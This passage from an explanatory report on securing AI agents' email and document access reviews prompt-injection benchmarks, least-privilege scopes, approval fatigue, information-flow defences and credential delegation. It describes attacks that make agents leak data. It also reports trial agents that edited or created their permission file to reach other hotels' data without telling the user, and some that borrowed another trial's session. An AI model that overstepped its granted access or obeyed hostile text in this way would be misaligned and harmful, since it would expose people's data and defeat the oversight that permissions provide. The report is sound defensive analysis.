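| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials in these tests, but it disclosed other data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so. GPT-5.1 forwarded credentials in at least 60% of the relevant cases and disclosed other data in 93%. A model that protects keys can therefore still disclose private information. Passwords are usually easy to recognise as secret, but a customer's name or a price may be appropriate in one email and not in another.

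Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that uses NVIDIA's OpenShell to restrict network connections and file access. Email attacks succeeded in 58.3% of cases, compared with 45% in ordinary OpenClaw. These results give no sign that isolating the agent protected it from hostile email, though they don't prove that the restrictions made it less safe, because the programs may differ in other ways.

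Both teams refined their attacks, and the ClawSafety emails appeared to come from trusted senders, so a crude email from a stranger may succeed less often than these percentages suggest. ClawSafety also counts an attack as successful when the harmful content appears in a finished email draft, which a person could still stop.

Newer models do better in some tests. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks through the files that agents use as memory, with ten trials for each model and goal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never disclosed credentials, though ten trials are too few to rule out an occasional leak. The weaker GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku sometimes disclosed them. But attacks that led agents to use tools without authorisation succeeded at high rates on every model except GPT-5.2, one of the weaker models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark whose attack routes include email, cites another 2026 study in which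 attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading models with defences in place.

Scoring errors can greatly change such results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) examined one benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if harmlessly. By that measure, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, but only 1.2% did when the scoring also checked what the agent had told the tool to do. For example, if the attacker's goal involved sending email, the first rule would count an agent as compromised for sending a customer an ordinary reply.

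Another fault removed 91% of the hostile texts before the agent could read them but still counted each as an attempted attack, which would make an agent look safer than it was. After the researchers corrected all the faults they had found, one model's attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero. The model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none of it. DTap inspects the simulated services, and ClawSafety requires the agent to complete the harmful action, so both are less likely to count harmless tool use as a successful attack.

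## Limiting what a connected agent can do

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the rights its task requires. The booking-software company's agent needs to find a customer's email, read it and reply, but not to delete messages, change the mailbox's settings or write to people who never contacted support. Narrow rights are not enough on their own, as Anthropic argues, but a stranger who manipulates the agent through an email cannot make it use a right that the connection lacks.

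### What Gmail's scopes permit

Suppose the company's mailbox is on Gmail. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can, and these are the main options:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers, but not the text of messages |
| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Sending email |
| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending email |
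| gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| Full access | All of this, and permanent deletion |

An agent that only summarises complaints can use gmail.readonly. One that also replies can add gmail.send, which is narrower than gmail.modify.

Gmail has no scope that lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send email. Google's *Method*, a reference page on creating drafts, lists three scopes that allow drafting: gmail.compose, gmail.modify and full access. All three also permit sending.

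The scopes are also too coarse for the support agent because none of them restricts the recipients or limits reading to one customer or to the past month.

Google's MCP server for Gmail partly makes up for the missing draft scope. Google lists nine tools, including one that creates a draft and none that sends. The draft tool takes recipients, a subject and a body, and Google's *MCP Tools Reference* notes that it does not yet support attachments. But the setup asks for gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, so the token permits sending. An agent that could read the token could probably bypass the server and send mail through Gmail's ordinary API. Keeping the token in a vault that releases it only to the MCP server limits the agent to the nine tools.

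### Checks outside the model

The company can add restrictions that Gmail lacks by putting a program between the model and the mail tool. The program checks each tool call against written rules, then forwards or blocks it. A hostile email cannot change these rules, even if it influences which calls the model makes.

OpenAI offers a simple version, a setting named "allowed_tools" that lists the tools an agent may call. Claude Code's rules can also cover commands, file paths and internet domains, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

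For the support mailbox, the company might write these rules:

- **Tools:** The agent may search mail, read a conversation, read a document and send a reply.
- **Recipients:** A reply may go only to the sender of the message it answers. The program takes that address from the mailbox and ignores any address the model supplies.
- **Paths:** The agent may open only the "customer policies" folder in the document store.
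- **Volume:** The agent may send 30 replies an hour, each of up to 2,000 characters.

A stranger now emails to ask about refunds. The email contains hidden instructions for the agent to find the unpublished price list and send it to a second address.

1. The model asks to read the email, and the program allows it.
2. The model asks for the refund policy, which is in the permitted folder.
3. The model follows the hidden text and asks for the price list. The program refuses, because the file is in another folder.
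4. The model writes a reply about refunds and adds the second address. The program removes that address and sends the reply to the stranger alone.

The stranger gets the refund policy and nothing else. But suppose the next email asks which bank account the company used for its last refund to Hillside Dental, a customer. The agent searches the mailbox, finds Hillside's account number and puts it in a short reply. The program sends the reply because the agent is allowed to search, the reply goes back to the sender, and its length is under the limit.

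Another rule could restrict searches to the sender's own messages. That would stop this disclosure but also hide an earlier complaint that the same practice sent from a different address. And no rule about recipients or length would stop the agent from promising a refund that the company doesn't owe.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure that takes several steps. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hostile note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so to detect the problem, the checking program would have to track where the report's contents came from.

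Rules also fail if the program misjudges what a tool does. Yan had a language model sort tools into categories such as deleting or spending, then simulated rules that each blocked one category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% that they should have let through. The company's list of four named tools avoids this problem, though someone has to update it when the tools change.

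### Drafts for approval

The company can instead have the agent save each reply as a draft. A support worker reads it, removes Hillside's account number if she notices it, and presses "send". This takes her time, and customers who write at night wait until morning. Automatic sending avoids the extra work and the delay, but nobody at the company can catch a bad reply before it reaches someone who should not have received it.

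Approval is only as good as the reviewer's attention. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 agent actions each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
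| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved more than half of the harmful actions when they saw the usual kind of prompt. Most of the improvement came from showing them more information. Adding a statement of combined effect brought a further gain, but that gain could be due to chance. For harmful actions that depended on a chain of several steps, the screen with that statement did no better than the log.

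Yan tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still approved these seven 40.3% of the time. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was reasonable to approve, and 88% of this group did. They approved the other six, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet, about 32% of the time.

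Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved everything individually. Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. People in all the groups reported a high sense of control.

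Both experiments took a single short session, whereas a support worker might review drafts every day for a year. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

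People also switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files and attributes 80 of them partly to users who let the agent act without asking. Those users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A platform that learns from such approvals could permanently allow actions that a user approved out of fatigue.

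A support worker has one advantage over many of these reviewers, because an email draft is in plain language and she can read exactly what the customer will receive. But she can't tell from the draft whether an account number belongs to the person asking. A useful approval screen would show the recipient next to the source of each fact in the reply.

### Labels that follow the data

A program can also make that comparison. Information-flow control labels data by its source, carries the labels through each step, and blocks a message if its labels don't allow it to go to the recipient.

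At the booking company, a label could be the set of people who may read something. Anyone may read the refund policy, while only Hillside and the company's staff may read Hillside's emails. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, then a reply based on sources s₁ to sₖ has the readers

R(reply) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₖ),

which means only the people who may read every source. The program sends the reply only if its recipient is in that set. A reply that draws on both the policy and Hillside's email can go to Hillside but not to the stranger, however politely the stranger asks.

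It is hard to tell which sources a reply draws on. A model can use anything in its context window, so a strict program has to assume that the model used everything. Once the agent has read Hillside's email, it can't send the stranger even a thank-you note in the same session. The company could start a new session for each customer, but the agent would still be blocked from replying if it opened the wrong email during a search.

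Hossain and colleagues built a strict monitor that records which files and messages go into each new file. It blocks an action if the action breaks the user's instruction or if its record is incomplete. They tested it with two small open-weight models in 120 hostile runs each. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor makes no calls to a language model, but it needs a complete record of the agent's steps. When the researchers removed part of that record, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

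### FlowSeal

FlowSeal relaxes the strict rule by having a second model check what a message contains. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, designed it for assistants with access to someone's private records. It works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the data's owner or an automatic process registers the protected records, along with who may receive them. Email senders and document permissions can supply some of these labels.
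2. A program called an interceptor handles every tool call and keeps track of the protected records that may have influenced the agent.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the interceptor looks up the destination. It allows trusted recipients and refuses blocked ones.
4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model receives only the relevant protected records and the proposed text. It answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
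5. After a refusal, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the data's owner for permission.

The agent cannot skip the check, and the second model never sees the conversation in which an outsider may have misled the agent.

Shim and colleagues also devised three attacks that contain no hidden instructions. In their example, Emily wants to get her former husband Mark's mental health diagnosis from Jane's agent.

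- In the workspace attack, Emily shares a page of "professional notes" and asks the agent to fill in Jane's section.
- In the omission attack, she lists true and false diagnoses and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The entries that remain are the answer.
- In the two-channel attack, she asks by email for the single word "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

The main test set had 105 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one three times per attack. They compared FlowSeal with defences that consist of instructions to the agent. The simpler prompt in the table tells the agent to verify consent before it shares anything. The stricter one sets out a fixed sequence of identity and consent checks.

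| | Simpler consent prompt | Stricter consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items leaked, workspace attack | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Private items leaked, omission attack | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Private items leaked, two-channel attack | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

One passage of the paper gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the two-channel attack, which makes little difference to the result. FlowSeal leaked far less than either prompt and completed almost as many harmless tasks as the simpler prompt. The table compares FlowSeal only with other defences, so it does not show how much an unprotected agent would leak.

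FlowSeal did much worse in scenarios where the owner would have agreed to share private data if asked. Only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences. FlowSeal's agents asked for permission less often. A support agent often has to send customers their own data, so a company using FlowSeal would need to mark each customer as a permitted reader in advance.

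The results also depend heavily on the second model. When the researchers replaced all its answers with "BLOCKED", the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they replaced them with "SAFE", the workspace attack leaked 24.9% of the private items. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrased information sometimes gets past this model, and that an attacker might split one fact across several harmless-looking messages.

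A small test also used real Gmail and Notion accounts, with invented data. The agent's Gmail inbox contained a sensitive email, and the attacker's request was on a Notion page. The omission attack leaked 34.7% of the private items from an agent with PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model gives advice that the agent can ignore. It leaked none from an agent with FlowSeal. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word in Notion, so it did not measure leaks through sent email or paraphrase.

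Prompt injection is outside FlowSeal's threat model. Shim and colleagues suggest using separate filters against it, but given Willison's criticism of filters, that is a weak plan for a public mailbox.

### CaMeL and later designs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses prompt injection directly. It uses two models and an ordinary program, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. For "answer the newest support email", the steps would be roughly these:

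1. A planning model sees the support worker's sentence but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the message, finds the customer's question, looks up the policy and replies to the sender.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the question.
3. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its source and checks the labels against a policy before it sends anything.

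Hidden text reaches only the second model, so it can distort the question but cannot add a step that searches for the price list. This design is less flexible because the planning model has to write its program before it knows what the customer wants.

Researchers disagree about how much this reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing design, reran CaMeL and found that with its policy checks on, it blocked every attack but became far less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Separating the two models is therefore not enough without the labels and the policy.

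Later work extends the design. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers cooperating agents. If a database agent passes hostile text to an email agent, the email agent's planning model may treat it as a trusted request, and the separation fails.

An attack can get past CaMeL's separation when the user has asked the agent to act on a document's contents. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document, for example, whoever writes the document controls the payment. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and CaMeL's designers consider it outside the system's threat model. A support email has similar influence, because the customer's question is supposed to determine the reply.

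### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | Does it depend on a model's judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Operations the token does not permit, even if someone steals it | Features that need a wider scope | No |
| Rules on tools, recipients, paths and volume | Calls that break a written rule | Upkeep, and refusal of legitimate exceptions | No, unless a model classifies the calls |
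| Human approval | Harmful messages that the reviewer notices | Staff time and slower replies | No, but it depends on a person's |
| Strict information-flow control | Messages whose sources conflict with the recipient | Legitimate messages, especially if records are incomplete | No, if the labels are correct |
| FlowSeal | Most attempts to talk an agent into revealing registered records | Many disclosures the owner would have approved | Yes, for unknown recipients |
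| CaMeL with policy checks | Hostile text that tries to change the agent's plan | Flexibility, and possibly much useful work | Models plan and read, but a program enforces the rules |

For the support mailbox, the company could start with Google's MCP server, keep its token in a vault, and have a support worker send the drafts. Folder rules would keep the price list out of reach, and a new session for each customer would reduce the mixing of data between customers. An ordinary program could still automatically send a fixed acknowledgement that the message has arrived, without giving a model access to the mailbox.

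## Shared, personal and agent-owned credentials

The support mailbox belongs to the whole booking-software company, so the agent can reasonably use one token for it whoever is asking. The document store is less simple, because employees may read different folders. When a salesperson asks the agent for a contract, the agent could fetch it with any of these:

- **A shared credential** is one credential that an agent uses on behalf of several people. The administrator sets it up once, and everyone's requests go out under the same account.
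- **A delegated credential** is a token one person grants so that the agent acts with that person's rights or fewer. The salesperson connects her own account, and the agent uses her token only for her requests.
- **An agent-owned account** is one that the company creates for the agent itself, with its own name and rights.

An agent-owned account becomes a shared credential once several people direct the agent. The account's name shows that an agent acted, but everyone who can instruct the agent can use the account's access through it. For ChatGPT agents shared within a company, OpenAI offers a choice between "end-user account" and "agent-owned account", and describes the latter as a shared connection.

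### Whose rights the agent uses

Suppose the company replaces its old document store, which accepts only passwords, with one that supports OAuth and has 12 folders. The agent's shared account can read all 12, but the salesperson is allowed to read only four.

With a shared credential, the agent can do whatever the credential permits within the platform's policy, whoever asks. With a delegated credential, it can do only what the person's own rights, the token's scopes and the policy all permit. If C is what the shared credential permits, U the person's rights, T the token's scopes and P the policy, then

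shared access = C ∩ P

delegated access = U ∩ T ∩ P.

An agent-owned account follows the shared rule, with the account's own rights as C.

If the policy allows all 12 folders, the shared account lets the salesperson get material from eight folders she cannot open herself, simply by asking the agent. A policy that limits the agent to six folders, including her four, would reduce the extra folders from eight to two. With a delegated token, the agent can read at most her four folders, and fewer if she grants it only some of them.

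Anthropic accepts this consequence of sharing in Claude Tag, a version of its agent that works in Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that someone who cannot open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if an administrator has given the channel access. Tenable, a security company, points out that nothing links the request to the requester's own rights in the connected service. It also quotes Anthropic's warning that access attached to a public channel goes to anyone who joins. The channel's membership settings therefore also control who can use the repository.

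Delegated credentials protect the company's folders from colleagues, but less well from outsiders. Suppose the managing director may read all 12 folders and grants the agent the same access. An outsider who manipulates her agent with a hostile email can reach all 12, whereas a shared account limited to two folders would expose only those. A delegated credential also doesn't control who sees the agent's answers. If the agent uses the director's token in a group conversation, everyone there can read what it finds.

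### The case for one shared account

Connecting three services for 40 people takes 120 sign-ins with delegated credentials and three with shared ones. The company can't always choose which kind to use. According to OpenAI, some apps in ChatGPT require each person to sign in, while others can use a connection an administrator has set up. For the company's old document store, delegation would have meant collecting up to 40 personal passwords. A shared read-only account would have been much safer.

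Shared credentials also suit work that runs when nobody is present. Suppose the salesperson wants a list of expiring contracts every Monday at six in the morning. If the platform uses her own token, it has to keep a refresh token and use her rights while she is asleep or on holiday. If the refresh token stops working, the lists stop until she signs in again, whereas a shared account doesn't depend on her.

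According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, Slack cannpause an agent's run for someone to sign in, so agents there generally rely on a shared connection or one that the agent's builder configured. In ChatGPT, by contrast, when someone shares a task that an outside event triggers, each recipient schedules a separate copy that uses the recipient's own connected apps and permissions, according to OpenAI.

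In a group conversation, it may be unclear whose rights should apply. Anthropic gives the example of three engineers and a product manager fixing a bug in one channel, and argues that no one person would always be the right choice. If the agent used one engineer's token, the others could ask it for her private documents. Claude Tag therefore uses no personal credentials in channels. Direct messages run on the person's own account, so they suit email drafts and other personal work. Tenable adds that people cannot bring extra rights into a channel through their own accounts, so the agent writes only to places that an administrator chose.

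A shared account can also have fewer rights than anyone who uses it. Anthropic suggests setting a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. If the salesperson may read four folders and a support worker may read three, with two in common, an account limited to those two gives neither of them new access. But the overlap can shrink with each additional member, and an account for all 40 employees might be able to read only the refund policy. The company would therefore need separate accounts for different groups. Claude Tag allows this by giving each private channel its own identity, while public channels share one.

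A shared account tends to gain rights because each group asks for the folders it needs. Anthropic reports that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start and reduce it later, but it also recommends starting with a few channels and extending access one grant at a time. The gradual approach is safer for the document store because the company can't undo a disclosure by narrowing the account's access afterwards.

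Anthropic plans to add a check so that Claude acts only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allow it. The access rule would then be C ∩ P ∩ U, and the salesperson would get only her four folders, even though the account can read 12. Someone would still have to decide whose permissions apply when a scheduled task starts with no requester.

### Logs, departing staff and stolen tokens

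If an agent deletes a contract using a shared credential, the document store's log contains only the shared account's name. If the agent platform keeps its own record of who asked for what, the administrator can look for the person who requested the deletion by matching the two logs by time. This takes work, and it fails if the platform's log is incomplete or several people were giving instructions at once. Auth0, which sells a vault for personal tokens, argues that a company with a shared key has no way of knowing whose request led to an action, but that is too strong if the platform keeps such a record.

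An account that only the agent uses at least separates the agent's actions from those of staff. Claude Tag records each network call made with the agent's credentials, and the connected service logs the same action under the agent's account. With a delegated token, the document store logs the action under the salesperson's name, and the log may not show whether she or the agent deleted the contract. It almost certainly won't show that a stranger's email prompted the deletion.

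Departing staff cause the most trouble when a shared credential comes from one person's account, as with the engineer's repository key that everyone's agent uses. If she leaves and the company closes her account, the agent loses access to the repository. If the company keeps the account open, the agent keeps working with a former employee's rights. OpenAI therefore recommends that any shared connection use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. With a delegated credential, closing the salesperson's account should also end the agent's access, which nobody else's work depends on.

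A thief who steals the shared token can read 12 folders, while the salesperson's token opens only four. The director's delegated token also opens 12, so a delegated token limits the damage only if its owner's rights are limited. It also doesn't limit the damage if the thief can open the platform's store of everyone's tokens. Auth0 compares an application with access to all its users' tokens to a single API key for all their data.

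Narrow access may lead people to work around the restrictions. If the agent can't open the contract that the salesperson needs before a meeting, she may paste its text into the chat or give the agent her password, and the vault then protects neither. Anthropic plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. A quick way to request an exception would give the salesperson less reason to bypass the vault.

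### Who may attach a credential to an agent

Under the rule in Anthropic's June 2026 guide, any API key for a workspace can attach any vault in that workspace, whether the credentials in it are personal or shared. Anthropic intends each vault to hold one person's credentials. The guide's example vault is named "Alice" and tagged with Alice's ID from the developer's own records. These labels help the developer find the right vault, but they don't restrict its use to Alice. An engineer with a key for the workspace could start a session with the managing director's vault and have an agent read her mail.

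The program behind the company's web page therefore has to choose the vault based on who signed in. Auth0 warns that a small mistake in such code could pass the wrong user's ID, and that if the agent makes the choice, an attacker could trick it into requesting someone else's credentials. The company can also give workspace keys to as few programs and people as possible, and put its most sensitive connections in a separate workspace.

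OpenAI's *Sandbox security* lists one pair of permissions for reading and creating sessions and a separate pair for reading and changing vaults, so a program can run agents without being able to replace their secrets. OpenAI's guides do not specify whether attaching a vault requires a vault permission, or which project members may attach a particular vault. A company should test this with a restricted key before relying on the separation. OpenAI recommends a dedicated project for each application or workload, which limits the effect of a key with too many permissions.

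For API keys in general, OpenAI allows a request only if both the key's permissions and its user's project role permit it. This resembles the overlap rule for delegated credentials, since a key with broad permissions does not give its user any rights beyond those of the role. Role changes can take up to 30 minutes to take effect, so a departing colleague's key may keep working for a while after an administrator removes their role.

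*Session Sharing & Credentials*, from the documentation for another agent platform, ACP, describes separate permissions for sessions and credentials. A user may view or message a session without automatically receiving every credential it can use, and reading a token requires a further permission. But a colleague who can message an agent may still get it to use a credential, so the company should also consider what the agent will do at that colleague's request.

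### How a service learns who is asking

Delegation becomes harder when a request passes through several programs. The salesperson signs in to the agent's web page, the platform calls an MCP server, and the MCP server calls the document store. Her sign-in does not give the MCP server a token for the document store.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. In this case it would work roughly as follows:

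1. The salesperson signs in, and the platform obtains a token that identifies her to the MCP server.
2. The MCP server sends this token to the authorization server. It also sends a token that identifies the agent, and it specifies the document store and the access it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens against its rules and issues a new token for the document store.
4. The MCP server fetches the contract with the new token.

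The new token can represent impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it identifies only the salesperson, and the document store cannot distinguish the agent's request from one she made herself. With delegation, it identifies her as the person whose rights are in use and the agent as the party acting for her. The document store can then log both names, or apply a stricter rule to agents, such as letting the salesperson delete contracts but preventing an agent from doing so on her behalf.

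If the agent hands the task to another agent, a further exchange can add the new agent to the token while keeping a record of the earlier one, but the standard does not require the authorization server to reduce the rights at each exchange. Token exchange also works only if the document store trusts the authorization server that issues the new token, and an old product with its own list of passwords cannot do this.

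The MCP server might instead send the salesperson's original token straight to the document store. The Model Context Protocol forbids this. Without the ban:

- The document store would have to accept tokens that the authorization server had issued for a different service. A dishonest MCP server that the salesperson used for something else could then replay her token at the document store.
- A program that held her token could bypass the MCP server and call the document store directly, which would make the server's limits on tools and volume useless.
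- The document store's log would show her token but not the MCP server that wrote the request, so an investigator could miss the program responsible.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) say the July 2026 revision of the specification partly protects against stolen tokens because it ties each token to one server. They add that the specification does not narrow rights when one agent hands work to another, or record the chain of agents.

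The ban on passing tokens along also leaves the choice of arrangement open. The second credential that the MCP server needs could be a token obtained through an exchange on the salesperson's behalf, or one account shared by everybody. With a shared account, the server can fetch files from all 12 folders for her unless it checks her rights, even though she signed in to it as herself.

Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication, so the choice between shared, personal and agent-owned credentials does not arise for those tools. All 119 servers using OAuth that were tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

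### Keeping the choice of customer away from the model

Even a correctly delegated credential can cover more than the current task needs. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Stochastic Deputy*, using a hotel-management system that their organisation runs. Many hotels share one database, and some users have access to several hotels. A typical tool for listing reservations takes a hotel's number as an argument. The server checks that the user has access to that hotel and returns the data.

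An agent's model chooses which hotel records to read, whereas in an ordinary program the code determines this. The model makes that choice after reading text that may come from an outsider. If the user is allowed to see three hotels, a hostile message about one can lead the agent to read the records of all three, and the requests will pass every check at the server. Baig and colleagues call an agent in this position a "stochastic deputy", a confused deputy whose choices can vary from run to run and which receives instructions and data through the same channel.

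Their design puts the boundary outside the model:

1. No tool has an argument that selects a hotel.
2. The server takes the list of permitted hotels only from the user's signed token. It discards any claim about identity that the request makes elsewhere.
3. Code below the tools adds this restriction to every database query, so the author of a new tool cannot forget it.
4. The restriction also covers any further table that a query draws on.
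5. One function masks telephone numbers, email addresses and most of each date of birth in all results.

The fourth rule matters because one customer's records can link to another's. A returning guest's booking at one hotel may point to a personal record that another hotel created. In one such link between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another customer's records. A query that restricted only the bookings would have disclosed guests' names and telephone numbers.

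The first rule has an exception. If a task requires a choice among the user's hotels, one tool lists the permitted hotels, the model chooses one, and the server checks the selection so that the model cannot go beyond what the user may see.

Baig and colleagues tested the effect of omitting the hotel argument from an agent's tools in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent's user had access to data from three hotels and was working on one. The researchers compared tools with a hotel argument, tools without it, and tools with the argument plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. They counted a leak whenever a tool returned data from a hotel other than the current one, using the server's log rather than the agent's own account.

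In the most revealing test, the user openly asked for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison.

| Version of the tool | Trials | Leaks through the tool | Leaks by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument | 41 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 0 | 12 |
| Hotel argument and an instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

With the argument, the server supplied the data in all 26 trials in which an agent requested it. The 15 agents that did not request it all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The instruction seems to have worked on Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. But zero leaks in 33 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%, and the older GPT and Gemini models were not tested in that version.

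The user was entitled to see all three hotels, so the agents' "leaks" went beyond the current task but did not show anyone forbidden data. A manager who wanted to compare the hotels would find the tool less useful without the argument.

The trials with hostile text provide weaker evidence for the design than Baig and colleagues claim. With the hotel argument, 46 of 132 attacks succeeded. Without it, or with the instruction, none of 108 did, which the researchers take as a sign that the interface withstands prompt injection. But only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models took part in those 108 trials, and both had resisted every attack when the argument was available, so removing it may have made no difference to them. The logical case for the design still holds, because a model cannot fill in an argument that does not exist.

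### Agents that changed their own permissions

Removing an argument cannot prevent leaks by another route, such as the 12 seen here. In the test setup, an ordinary file listed the hotel that the agent could access, and some agents could also run commands and edit files. After the tool gave them only the current hotel, 11 of 13 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of 13 on GPT-5.4-mini got the server to use a different hotel without telling the user. Claude did not change the hotel in any of its 29 trials without the argument, including 15 in which it had the same kind of file access.

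Seven of the 12 agents edited the file the server had given them, and five created a new one. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar file locations and found only those five. To find the other seven, the researchers had to compare the hotel in use at each call with the one they had assigned.

In the real system, a cryptographic signature protects the list of hotels, so an agent would need the identity provider's private key to forge it. Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials, and the deployed server rejected them all. They did not test the server with a valid token, but in a separate test, the code behind the login returned only data that a real user was allowed to see.

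A signature would not stop an agent from using someone else's valid token. Some agents in the experiment used the session file of a neighbouring trial, and their actions were logged under the trial that owned the file. One Claude trial appeared to have obeyed a hostile instruction because another agent had used its session. Similarly, if one employee's agent at the booking company can read the salesperson's delegated token, its actions could be logged under the salesperson's name. Personal tokens therefore need the same isolation as shared ones if the company wants to know who did what.

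The results come from a single system, and the test on live data covered one user's set of rights. The deployed version also enforces the third rule with the weaker of two methods. An application module adds the restriction, but its database account can read every customer's data, so code that bypasses the module is unrestricted. With the stronger method, the database itself refuses such access. Baig and colleagues tried this only on a local copy, because changing the live database requires approval.

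Isolation in the deployed version is slow for users with many hotels. A query took about one second for a user with 10 hotels and about 10 seconds for one with 15, mainly because the database lacked a suitable index. The system also adds 638 milliseconds to every request by opening a new database connection, because a reused one could carry the previous user's permissions into the next user's request.

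### Narrowing rights at each handover

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Suppose the salesperson asks for a renewal offer for Hillside Dental, and the main agent has a second agent read Hillside's current contract. On Anthropic's platform, a session's vault applies to every agent in the session, and an agent can use a stored credential if its own definition includes the matching server. A developer can keep the second agent out of the document store by omitting that server from its definition. If the definition includes the server, the second agent uses the same token as the main agent, even though it needs only one file.

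Dantuluri and Sundi propose to issue a narrower token at each handover. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles. They assume that an attacker fully controls what every model writes, and ask whether an agent can still exceed the authority that someone gave it. Under their design, the contract task would go like this:

1. The salesperson signs in, and a token records the rights she grants to the main agent.
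2. The main agent asks a trusted program, the authorization broker, for a token for the second agent.
3. The broker issues one that permits only reading Hillside's contract, expires soon and works only for the second agent's program.
4. The second agent asks to read the file. The broker checks the token and adds the whole chain, from the salesperson to the second agent, to a log that is hard to alter unnoticed.
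5. If someone revokes the salesperson's grant, the tokens that came from it stop working too.

Each of these functions exists in some current standard, but Dantuluri and Sundi found none that provides them all. They compared nine standards, including these:

| Standard | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect, from the OpenID Foundation | The identity of the person who signed in | Narrower rights at each handover |
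| OAuth token exchange | A record of who acts for whom | A token that works for only one holder |
| SPIFFE | An identity for each program, with automatic key replacement | Narrower rights at each handover |
| DPoP | A token that works for only one holder | A record of who acts for whom |
| Macaroons | Limits that a holder can add but not remove | Automatic key replacement |

Three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, provide none of the eight protections on the researchers' list by default. The researchers tested LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, so developers who use them have to add one.

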